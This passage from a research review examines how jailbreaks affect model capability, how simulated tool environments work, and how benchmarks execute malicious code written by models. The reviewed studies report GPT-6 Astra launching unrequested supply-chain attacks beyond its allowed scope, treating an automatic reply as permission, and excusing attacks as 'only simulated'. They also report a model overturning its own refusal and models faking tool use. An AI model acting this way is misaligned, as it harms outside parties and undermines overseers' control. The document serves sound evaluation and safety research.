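| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to bioweapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
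| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| Average loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The models in between fit the trend, with average losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5. CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two-thirds of the remaining loss in the strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Without that benchmark, the average loss would be about 3.5%. On CloningScenarios, maximum thinking raised the model's accuracy by 21 points without a bypass but only about half as much with one, so the bypass methods interfered with some of the extra reasoning.

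Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy over all questions, so any refusal after the bypass lowers the score. This can make these losses look larger, but never smaller, than they would under Nikolić and colleagues' definition of the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best result, both with and without the bypass. An attacker who cared about the answer would probably experiment in a similar way.

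An average over 28 methods may still overstate how much accuracy a well-resourced attacker would lose. Most of the methods fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. But one method got past them on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three models that the classifiers protect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety case shouldn't rely on bypasses making a model much less capable. The finding is awkward for a company that sells the models, which makes it somewhat more credible, but nobody has yet repeated the study on another company's models.

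### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about which models count as capable. On WMDP Bio, Llama 3.1 405B normally answered 82.8% of questions correctly in the 2025 study, and Haiku 4.5 answered 82.2% in the 2026 one. If that benchmark is a fair guide, the largest Llama model was about as capable as the weakest Claude model, which also lost a lot of accuracy. The 2025 study may simply not have included a model strong enough to show the decline. (The two studies worded their questions differently, so the comparison is rough.)

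They also used different bypass methods. The two with the highest tax on school mathematics in 2025 weren't among the 28 that Zhu and colleagues tested. Most of those 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. We therefore can't conclude that the tax has fallen from 92% to 7.7%. The comparison within the 2026 study is better evidence of a decline, because each benchmark used the same questions and methods for every model.

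### Correcting a willingness score

These results suggest that willingness scores overstated harm most for weak models, which often agreed to help and then failed. A discount applied to the compliance rate to correct for this may be far too large for a strong model if it was estimated on a weak one. After a bypass, Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Applying the same discount to Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking gives a predicted accuracy of 56%, but its actual accuracy after a bypass is 87%.

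A strong model that complies with a harmful request may deliberately give a flawed answer, which could make its compliance look more dangerous than it is. Models from the same family differ widely in how often they do this, so a developer can't assume that a particular model will. Any reduction in the estimated danger has to be based on measurements of that model.

It's also unclear how well the 2026 result applies to malicious code. None of the five benchmarks requires the model to write a program, and Zhu and colleagues don't report running any model-written code. Writing a working attack usually takes many dependent steps, so small losses at each step can compound. If a bypass made each of ten required steps 5% less likely to succeed, the attack's chance of success would fall by about 40%.

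A preliminary experiment in the same paper gives some reason to take this seriously. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a bypass method, and nine bypass methods reduced that score by an average of 40%. The same model without maximum thinking lost about 11% on the multiple-choice benchmarks. However, the researchers tried only one way of adapting the methods to agents, and the agents often failed to follow them. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the method, so an attacker who found the right one might lose very little performance.

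Nikolić and colleagues suggested measuring the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks in cybersecurity, where researchers can check results reliably. A direct test would give the same programming tasks to a helpful-only model and to its safeguarded version after a bypass, then run both sets of programs against a target. Neither study did this. Until someone does, it is risky to assume that a strong model's attack code gets much worse after a bypass.

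## Tests in which the model's tools are simulated

An agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. In a simulated environment, a prepared script or a second language model supplies the results. Such a test can show more than a single written answer does, because the tester can see whether the agent finishes a harmful task or stops partway. But the agent is reacting to made-up results from the first command onwards.

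### One exchange with an invented result

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a workout for Tuesday at six in a fitness app, and the agent calls the app's scheduling tool. The real tool's code would check the calendar, find another session at that hour and return an error, so the agent could suggest a different time. In a simulated environment, that code doesn't run. A language model reads the call, which looks valid, and writes a typical confirmation. The agent tells the user that the workout is booked, and the tester records a completed task.

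The calendar clash is hypothetical, but models do make this mistake. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the results of 400 tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one call with "Workout scheduled successfully" when the real program had returned an error.

The same thing can happen in a hacking test. If an agent types a command with an option that doesn't exist, a real machine prints an error message. A simulator may instead print what the command would have produced if the option had existed. The agent then appears to have broken into a system with a command that would have failed on a real machine.

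### ToolEmu and AgentHarm

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early benchmark with simulated tools. It covers 36 toolkits, and a language model generates the tool results and grades the agent's behaviour. The users in its scenarios mean no harm, so it tests for accidents rather than misuse. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it reported, so nearly a third were false positives. That figure does not measure how many real failures the simulation missed.

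Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a language model for either job. AgentHarm has 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories such as fraud and cybercrime, or 440 counting variants that add hints or leave out details. Each task requires two to eight of the benchmark's synthetic tools, which give fixed replies. In a task about a forged passport, for example, the search tool returns the same two made-up addresses whenever the query contains the word "passport". The grading code checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. An LLM judge checks only what the email asks for.

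Each harmful task has a benign counterpart. In the counterpart to the forged passport task, the agent emails a consulate about a lost passport. A model that does badly on both versions probably can't use the tools well, whether or not it tends to refuse harmful requests.

The *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the HAL team at Princeton, has results for six models from 2024. An agent receives partial credit for each grading check it passes.

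| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Harm score, all harmful tasks | Harm score when it didn't refuse | Benign score when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.1% | 7.5% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 11.6% | 92.0% | 80.5% |
| o1 | 75.6% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 15.0% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 46.6% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.5% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 74.1% |

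Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more often than Llama 3.1 405B but has the higher harm score, because it did nearly everything right on the tasks it accepted. Llama's low score seems to owe a lot to its trouble with the tools, since it did about as badly on the benign tasks. A refusal rate alone would have put the two models in the opposite order. (Claude's 92% comes from only the 12% of tasks that it didn't refuse, which may have been the easier ones.)

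Even so, the score measures only whether an agent took the right steps. The search for a forger always succeeds if the query contains the right word, and nobody replies to the email.

### How well models predict what a command does

Fixed scripts are predictable, but someone has to write one for every tool. A language model can generate replies to any command, but they may be inaccurate. EnvSimBench measures their accuracy by comparing them with what happens when the tool runs.

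Liu and colleagues gave each model a tool call, the tool's source code and the data stored before the call, and asked it to predict the message the tool would return and every change to the stored data. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with extended reasoning turned off. GLM-5 predicted messages best overall, so the table uses it as the example.

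| Changes to the stored data | GLM-5: message exactly right | GLM-5: data exactly right | Data exactly right, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% | 36–72% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% | 8–28% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% | 24–36% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% | 6–30% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 70% | 28% | 4–28% |

The models were almost perfect when a call changed nothing, but rarely got all the changes right when there were several. The recovery in the last row comes from repetitive updates, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. When a call made at least three changes and the predicted data was wrong, four of the models still got the message exactly right 50–64% of the time. An agent that reads such a message has no way of noticing the error. The error may come up only later, when the agent looks for something that should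 be there but is missing from the simulator's data.

These numbers probably make simulators look worse than they are for safety testing. One wrong field fails a call, even if that field is a timestamp from the computer's clock, which no model could have predicted and which would rarely change what an agent does next. On the other hand, the models were given the tool's source code and the correct data at the start of every call. A simulator in a long test often has neither and has to build on its own earlier mistakes.

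The benchmark also uses ordinary tools, such as booking and login systems, so its error rates don't apply to a test of hacking. But its results suggest that a simulator is likely to be more reliable when an agent is looking around a network than when it installs a program or creates an account, because the last two steps change several things at once. They are also the steps where a tester most needs to know whether an attack worked.

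### OpenAI's simulated tool calls

OpenAI simulates tools to forecast how a model will behave after release. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. This is harder for agents because their next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses.

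Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried simulating tools on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator several aids, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

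The aids included the original record, so that a repeated call could get the same result as before, and a database of past tool calls with their replies. The simulator also had read-only access to network services and a copy of the code the employee had been working on, in a container where it could run commands that didn't need the network. The environment was therefore only partly simulated, because some results came from commands that were actually run.

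The invented results fooled GPT-5.4, so they were plausible, but EnvSimBench shows that plausible results can be wrong. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known behaviour. When OpenAI used GPT-5.4 itself to simulate GPT-5.4's work as a coding agent, the rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real rates.

A separate experiment on ChatGPT conversations shows that an inaccurate test environment can badly distort a forecast. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have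 been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, rather than the tools, and they have since changed that software.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave models a difficult hacking challenge and watched whether they attacked anyone outside it. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that the target depends on. The environment was wholly simulated because the institute couldn't responsibly test this behavior on real targets. The study came after several real cases, including the institute's own July 2026 runs with live internet access.

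In each scenario, the agent had to break into a particular machine, and its instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope. The internet seemed to be accessible, apparently by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like the ones long-running agents write for themselves when they run out of space for the full history. According to the summary, every approach so far had failed. It didn't suggest a supply-chain attack.

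Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented everything the agent then saw, writing the output of each command and playing the outside developers. It could redo a reply if it had made a mistake. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, to see what the tested model itself would do. The classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

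In a typical attack, Astra noticed that the target used some open-source software, wrote malicious code for it, created a fake identity, and asked the software's maintainer to accept the code under a misleading description. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

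The researchers ran several follow-up tests on the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing. With the standard instructions, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced this to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on a gap in the instructions, though four attempts after such a clear instruction is still a bad result.

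Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The reply was always the same automatic message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

### Why this measures propensity

The 29% measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the chance. It isn't a compliance rate, since nobody had asked for a supply-chain attack. Although Souly and colleagues describe these attacks as complete, it isn't a success rate either, because a run counted even if the simulated maintainer rejected the malicious code.

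The code never ran. When Astra tried to test it before sending it off, a language model made up the results. A language model also decided whether the website accepted the fake account and how suspicious the maintainer was. The study therefore doesn't show whether the code would have crashed on a real computer, whether a real maintainer would have spotted it at once, or whether the attack would have worked better against a busy volunteer than against Opus 5.

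The comparison between models doesn't measure willingness alone, because reaching the last stage also took some skill. Many runs ended with the agent stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or unable to get a disposable email address. If Astra is better at getting past such obstacles, it would reach the last stage more often than Sol even if both were equally willing to attack. Souly and colleagues point out that longer runs might have produced higher rates for the same reason.

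A language model wrote the scenarios from a description of the situations most likely to make a model attack outsiders. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model will ever do so, but the rate depends on how well the scenarios were chosen. Astra's 29% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often it would attack outsiders in hacking challenges generally.

### When the model suspects a simulation

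Souly and colleagues regard simulation awareness as the main potential limitation of their study. This is a model's belief, correct or mistaken, that its surroundings are simulated, which differs slightly from awareness of being tested. Astra's instructions already stated that it was taking part in a hacking challenge, but it had to work out whether the developers and software outside the challenge were real.

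The simulating model's mistakes were a serious problem in early versions of the test, including the version behind the results in Astra's system card. The researchers gave the simulating model tools to compute things it tended to get wrong, such as hashes (long strings used to identify files). They also told it to watch for signs that the agent had noticed an error, and to go back and fix it. Even so, Astra often discussed whether parts of its environment were real. For example, it correctly found a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, and it sometimes argued that an attack was acceptable because the surroundings were artificial. It seemed to do this more often than the older models, which may explain part of its higher attack rate, though the researchers couldn't establish how much.

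They give three reasons for concern anyway. First, Astra often attacked when it was unsure whether its targets were real, and sometimes after describing a target as probably real. Second, its talk of simulation may have been an excuse. Astra once claimed that a hash must be fake because it had 63 characters, when the hash had the correct 64. Third, the attacks broke the rules of the challenge whether or not the targets were real.

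The first reason seems the strongest, since an agent that attacks under uncertainty will sometimes harm real people. The third is true, but breaking a rule in what you believe is a game is much less alarming than harming someone. The miscounted hash doesn't really show that Astra was making excuses, because a model can sincerely believe something false. But a sincere mistake would be dangerous too. A model that mistakes real systems for fake ones may attack them because of this, and its behaviour in a simulation would then predict its behaviour on real systems fairly well.

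Suspicion can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is checking, a test will underestimate how often it misbehaves after release. So a tester who knows that a model was suspicious still doesn't know which way to correct the result.

OpenAI's use of real conversations is one way to reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional evaluations. But this works only for situations that occur in ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and there aren't many real conversations in which an agent has run out of ideas and is considering an attack on a stranger. Testers have to invent such situations, and the model may notice that they are invented.

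### What to simulate and what to run

Simulation may be the only responsible way to test a dangerous and rare situation. The institute could run hundreds of attacks on open-source projects because none of the projects were real. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more routine use at the bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents before customers use them. Nubank simulates any tool that would change something, and accepts that this leaves the effects on its real systems untested.

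Errors in the simulated results can make a model appear more or less harmful than it would with real tools. If every simulated command succeeds, an agent will get further into an attack than it would in reality. But Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often cause misaligned behaviour, so a simulator that never produces a failure may miss some of it. An unrealistically difficult obstacle would stop an agent that a real website might have let through.

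A simulation is therefore most useful for finding out whether a model will attempt something, and for comparing its behaviour under two sets of instructions with the same simulator, as in the test with the added sentence about scope. To learn whether the attack would have worked, a tester could save the code the agent wrote and run it in a sandbox against a replica of the target. The institute's paper doesn't report any such test of Astra's code.

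## Tests that run the generated code

A tester who runs a model's code can check whether it starts and finishes without an error (its executability) or whether it has the intended effect on the target. Code can easily run without an error and still not have that effect.

### JAWS-Bench

Saha and colleagues built JAWS-Bench to find out how much of the malicious code that coding agents agree to write would run. Each task puts an agent in a folder, or workspace, with one of three starting points:

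- In the empty workspace, the agent gets one of RMCBench's 182 text-to-code requests and has to write the program from nothing.
- In the single-file workspace, the agent gets one of 100 malicious programs with a piece missing and has to fill the gap.
- In the multi-file workspace, the agent gets one of 180 small malicious projects and has to write the body of one missing function.

The workspaces, from empty to multi-file, represent attackers of increasing skill. But an attacker who supplies nearly all of a project needs little from the agent, so a high score in the multi-file workspace is weaker evidence of uplift than the same score in the empty one.

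The agent is OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that works with different language models. It gets one run per task, with up to 100 steps. Four judges then assess the result in order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the files and decides first whether the agent refused, then whether the output is harmful. If the output is harmful, parsers check every file for syntax errors. Finally, a judging agent, which can read and run the files but not edit them, works out how to build and start the program and tries to do so in an isolated container. The program passes if it builds, starts and finishes with exit code 0.

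Saha and colleagues compared the first two judges' verdicts with their own labels on 100 outputs and found three disagreements, all about whether an output was harmful or unclear. They also checked 50 verdicts on whether a program ran and agreed with all of them.

### How much of the accepted code ran

Saha and colleagues divide all four counts by the total number of prompts. Dividing one rate by another therefore gives the share of cases that survived the steps in between. For the whole sequence in the empty workspace, this pass-through is

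$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{code that ran, as a share of all prompts}}{\text{requests accepted, as a share of all prompts}} = \frac{27.21\%}{60.52\%} \approx 45\%$$

(The rounded figures in the abstract, 27% and 61%, give 44%.) The table shows the averages across models.

| Share of all prompts | Empty | Single file | Multi-file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted | 60.5% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
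| Output also judged harmful | 57.8% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| Code also parsed | 52.3% | 26.0% | 59.9% |
| Code also ran | 27.2% | 4.3% | 31.3% |
| Pass-through, from accepted to ran | 45% | 6% | 37% |

In the empty workspace, most of the loss comes at the last step, running the code. About 95% of accepted requests led to output that the judge labelled harmful, and 91% of that output parsed, but only 52% of the code that parsed also ran. The judge filters out very little, partly because its instructions require it to label an output harmful if the code implements what the request describes or if the agent wrote only a guide to writing such code.

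The averages for the empty workspace cover seven models, while the other two columns cover six. Without the seventh model, Llama 3 8B, the empty-workspace averages are 56% accepted and 28% running. For the same six models, supplying a nearly complete project raised acceptance by 28 percentage points but raised the share of code that ran by only about 3. Measuring only acceptance would have made the increase in danger look much larger.

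Some of the failures in the multi-file workspace may not be the tested agent's fault. A version of Mistral without safety training wrote the projects. Saha and colleagues kept those that passed an automated inspection of the code, that VirusTotal's code-reading service flagged as malicious, and that they themselves judged to match the intended type of malware. None of these checks involved running the project. If a project was already broken when they removed the function, an agent could write a correct replacement and still fail the test that runs the code.

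In the single-file workspace, the biggest loss comes at parsing. In about half of the runs, an edit failed at least once because the agent couldn't find the text it wanted to replace. In about 11% of runs, the agent never solved the problem. These are failures to use an editing tool, and are little evidence of whether the model could write the malicious part.

It also distorts the compliance rate. The refusal judge has to count a file that still contains the placeholder as a refusal, so an agent that tries to help but can't edit the file looks safe. Mistral Large's compliance fell from 77% in the empty workspace to 57% in the single-file one, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74% to 56%. Saha and colleagues attribute these models' weaker results to trouble with the placeholder rather than to better safeguards.

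### Differences between models

The next table gives the pass-through for each model in the empty workspace. The figures for Llama 3 8B are approximate because they combine rates published separately for two kinds of request.

| Model | Accepted | Ran | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 87% | about 22% | about 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 41.5% | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 77.1% | 41.2% | 53% |
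| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 22.7% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7% | 33.7% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.0% | 19.4% | 59% |
| o1 | 24.1% | 10.3% | 43% |

Llama 3.1 70B accepted far more requests than Qwen3-235B but produced running code for fewer of them. Llama 3 8B accepted more than two and a half times as many requests as GPT-4.1, yet its code ran only slightly more often overall. Compliance is still some guide to how much running code a model produces, since the two models that accepted the fewest requests also produced the least. The rank correlation between compliance and running code is about 0.6, though with seven models that is a very rough estimate.

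The wording of a request affected pass-through much less than the choice of model did. When the requests contained openly malicious keywords, the seven models accepted 47% on average and produced running code for 22%. When the requests described the same kinds of program without those words, the models accepted 74% and produced running code for 32%. Accepted requests were therefore about as likely to result in running code with the keywords (47%) as without them (44%).

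How often agents produce running code also depends on the type of malware. Across models in the empty workspace, agents accepted 67% of requests for adware and produced running code for 56%. They accepted 72% of requests for rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence deep in an operating system, but produced running code for only 26.5%. Saha and colleagues attribute such drops to what these programs require of their environment and to the difficulty of building them. A program that needs a particular operating system may fail in a general-purpose container even if its code would run on that system.

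### What a clean exit leaves open

In one example in the JAWS-Bench paper, GPT-4.1 refuses a request for a tool that floods a server with traffic. The agent software then automatically tells it to carry on and not to ask for human input, and GPT-4.1 writes what it describes as an educational simulation of network traffic. Saha and colleagues reasonably count this as an overturned refusal. But if the program only simulates traffic, it could exit cleanly and pass the running test without being able to harm a server.

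This kind of reversal may be common. Saha and colleagues found that, on openly malicious requests, models working as agents produced harmful output 1.6 times as often, on average, as the same models answering directly. They trace the increase to later steps in which the agent plans, uses tools and gradually expands partial code into full programs. GPT-4.1 showed no increase because it often stopped to ask for clarification and got no answer.

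A working program can also fail the test if it is meant to keep running, as spyware may be. Saha and colleagues give no separate rule for such programs. The judging agent may have made sensible exceptions. If it did, a team that applied the criterion strictly would get a lower rate from the same code.

Programs that attack other machines are also hard to test by running them. Saha and colleagues restricted network access for safety and don't describe providing machines for the programs to attack. Without a target, a program might crash when it fails to connect, or it might handle the error and exit normally. Code for network attacks ran for 44% of requests, a higher rate than for viruses or rootkits, but some of those programs may have exited normally without reaching a target.

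It's also uncertain whether every program was run. The judging agent is instructed to attempt to run the code, but also to "simulate or describe the execution steps". A published sample of its output describes an error that a program "would raise", which sounds more like a prediction from reading the code than a report of a crash. A manual check of 50 verdicts suggests that the agent's conclusions were accurate anyway, but a tester who wants a true live-code result should keep the exit code and error log of each run rather than rely on the agent's description.

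These errors work in both directions, so the share of requests that produced a working attack could be higher or lower than 27%. The figure measures how often agents wrote code that seemed harmful and ran cleanly.

### Looking for the effect

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for coding agents, gave them 4,050 risky tasks in 25 scenarios, such as deleting an important system file. After each run, a script checked the container for the intended effect, in this case whether the file was gone. The result could be a refusal, a failed attempt or a successful attempt. A model that agreed to delete the file but used the wrong command would count as a failed attempt, whereas a compliance rate would treat it as a success.

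Before adding a task, they also ran the risky code themselves, without an agent, and confirmed that the script detected the damage. This positive control rules out a broken container or script as an explanation for a low score. JAWS-Bench has no equivalent for its multi-file projects.

Where a task left no lasting change on the machine, the scripts checked the output for expected words instead. This is weaker evidence, since an agent might print the right words without having done the task. The overall success rates also combine very different kinds of harm. About half of the scenarios come from a catalogue of common programming weaknesses, and an agent could "succeed" by running a program that generates random numbers insecurely. Although RedCode's attack success rate is based on observed results, it therefore doesn't measure how often cyberattacks succeed.

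Some effects occur only while the program is running, and a check afterwards would miss them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded what happened during the run. It is a collection of malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people can add to AI coding agents. It is meant to test detection tools, but its method of confirming an attack would also suit a test of a model's harmfulness.

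A version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed wrote most of the malicious skills. For skills that contained malicious code, it also had to list signs that would show the attack happening, such as a connection to a particular address, access to a particular file or the launch of a particular command. A real coding agent then used the skill in a container while monitoring software recorded network, file and process activity. A skill passed if one of the listed signs appeared or if a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, was at least 70% confident that an expected behaviour had occurred. If a skill failed, the first model got feedback and revised it, up to three times.

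Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rates were 94.5% for skills with malicious code, 91.9% for those that split the attack between code and written instructions, and 75.8% for those that relied on instructions alone. Within the last group, the rate was 88.2% for instructions to take an outward action, such as stealing a file, and 72.0% for instructions meant to change the agent's role, goals or answers.

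The evidence is much stronger for code than for instructions. Half of the successful code-based skills produced at least seven matching signs. Attacks through instructions produced none, so GPT-5.4-mini judged them from the agent's reply. These attacks could pass even if the agent recognised and refused the malicious instruction, because the researchers wanted examples that a detector ought to catch. That makes sense for their purpose, but it means the 75.8% isn't a success rate for attacks.

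The 94.5% figure has weaknesses too. One sign of an attack was enough to count a skill as successful, and that sign could be an attempted connection to the attacker's address, which doesn't prove that any stolen data arrived. The model that wrote the attack also wrote the list of signs, so the list could have been easy to satisfy. Two security researchers reviewed 300 of the successful skills, including the records of what happened, and agreed that all were malicious and correctly labelled. This makes widespread mislabelling unlikely, but it doesn't show that each attack would have run to completion.

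### Antivirus alarms

Antivirus software can't reliably show whether malicious code works. VirusTotal, which passes a file to many companies' scanners, is easy to use and doesn't require a replica target. But a scanner can flag a file because it resembles known malware, even if the file crashes on its first line. It can also miss a new program that works but resembles nothing in its records.

RedCode shows how hard the results are to interpret. In a separate part of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues asked models to write code from 160 descriptions of functions in eight categories of malware. GPT-4 judged 79.4% of the programs from an agent based on DeepSeek-Coder to be complete, the highest rate, but VirusTotal flagged only 4.4% of that agent's programs. It flagged at most 5.6% of any agent's programs.

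Neither number measures how many of the programs worked. The agents could see GPT-4's score and comments and revise their code in response, so the first figure partly reflects their ability to satisfy the judge. Guo and colleagues interpret the low VirusTotal rate as a sign that the code was much less malicious than malware written by people. The rate might equally be low because the scanners hadn't seen similar code before.

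MalSkillBench makes the second explanation more plausible. VirusTotal flagged 21.6% of the benchmark's malicious skills, but 87.9% of the 703 that the researchers had collected from public sites, most of which came from a few large campaigns that delivered known kinds of malware. It therefore flagged only about 7% of the remaining skills, nearly all of which had passed the runtime check. Many of these contained malicious instructions but no malicious code, and a virus scanner may not look for such instructions. But even if every skill VirusTotal flagged in this group contained malicious code, it flagged only about 12% of those that did.

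VirusTotal raised only 4 false alarms on 4,000 harmless skills, so an alarm is good evidence that somebody meant a file to do harm. It doesn't establish that the file works, and the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that the file fails.

### Exploits that run but don't work

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in a target. It has to match the target's software closely, so code that runs may well do nothing useful. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured both whether the code ran and whether it worked, in 12 scenarios based on vulnerable web applications. The researchers gave each model a description of one flaw, the target's address and the aim of the attack, and asked for either a Python script or a command for an existing tool. They then tried the result against the target.

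On average across nine models, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors, but only 26% had the intended effect. Unwillingness explains almost none of the failures, since the models refused in 4 of 324 runs and the researchers repeated those runs so that refusals wouldn't count as lack of skill. A compliance rate for the same tasks would have been about 99%.

How often a model's code ran was also a poor guide to how often it worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus had nearly identical syntax scores, 72% and 73%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's exploits had the intended effect 11% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen-Plus's.

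Unlike the JAWS-Bench figures, the averages of 69% for syntax and 26% for effect can't be used to calculate what share of the exploits that ran also worked. For commands, Qwen-Max scored 0.01 on syntax and 0.95 on effect, which is impossible if both scores are shares of the same set of attempts. Both formulas use the total number of runs, but Yang and colleagues also write that they checked the effect only for code with valid syntax.

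The reasons for failure help explain why an LLM judge might mistake broken code for a working exploit. In nearly half of the failed samples that Yang and colleagues examined, the model had left out required parameters. One exploit needed twelve, and GPT-4o supplied four. In about a third, the model had changed or dropped unusual characters that the attack depended on, apparently treating them as mistakes. Other exploits misused a tool or relied on files that didn't exist. Someone reading such code could see the right type of attack on the right flaw and easily miss the detail that stopped it from working.

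Claude 3.7 was among the worst at writing working exploits, at 11%, but Yang and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), while the other models had much higher limits. This limit could have cut off longer scripts. Only half of its Python scripts had valid syntax, compared with 74% on average, which fits this explanation. A low score in a live-code test can come from a setting that an attacker would change.

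The averages also describe first attempts. When Yang and colleagues gave models 36 exploits with syntax errors, along with the error messages, the models repaired 62% of them within five tries, though nobody checked whether the repaired versions had the intended effect. A separate experiment suggests that further attempts can make a large difference. The researchers built an automated sequence around GPT-4o that tried every flaw it had selected and revised each failing exploit up to five times. When they supplied expert answers about which flaws existed and which to attack first, the sequence completed the whole attack in 67% of runs, even though GPT-4o's individual exploits had worked only 27% of the time. Without those answers, it succeeded in 31% of runs.

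PentestEval also includes a baseline that JAWS-Bench lacks. Yang and colleagues searched Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits, for one that fitted each task. This approach produced the intended effect in 5.6% of cases, compared with 26% for the models. The difference suggests that the models could do more than retrieve a well-known tool. But it doesn't measure uplift, because a person without a model could also read about the flaw and write or adapt an exploit.

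### Why the success rates differ so much

A small model with its refusals removed produced code that passed MalSkillBench's runtime check 94.5% of the time, while larger models produced working exploits 26% of the time in PentestEval. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A malicious skill runs on a machine where an agent has already agreed to execute it, so a script that reads a file or opens a connection doesn't have to bypass any protection. An exploit has to use a specific flaw to get past the target's normal restrictions.

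MalSkillBench also gave its model more help, including examples from real malicious software and feedback after failures. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3.5-35B is better at hacking than the models in PentestEval. It shows that when a model doesn't refuse, getting code that acts as intended is fairly easy for some kinds of malware. For those tasks, refusal could be the main obstacle, and a compliance rate might be a reasonable stand-in for working code, though it would be a very poor one for exploits.

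### A zero from older models

The most extreme gap between willingness and results comes from a small study of university teaching exercises. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) asked five models to write exploits for five deliberately vulnerable programs. They used each program in its original form, without comments, and in an altered form with meaningless variable and function names, intended to stop models from recognising the exercise and repeating a solution from their training data. GPT-4o played the attacker, reading each answer and asking for improvements for up to 15 rounds.

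GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small models without safety training cooperated in 93–97% of their responses, while Llama 3 8B cooperated in 27%. None of the five produced a correct exploit for any of the altered programs, though some may have solved two of the originals. GPT-4o came closest, typically making one or two errors per attempt.

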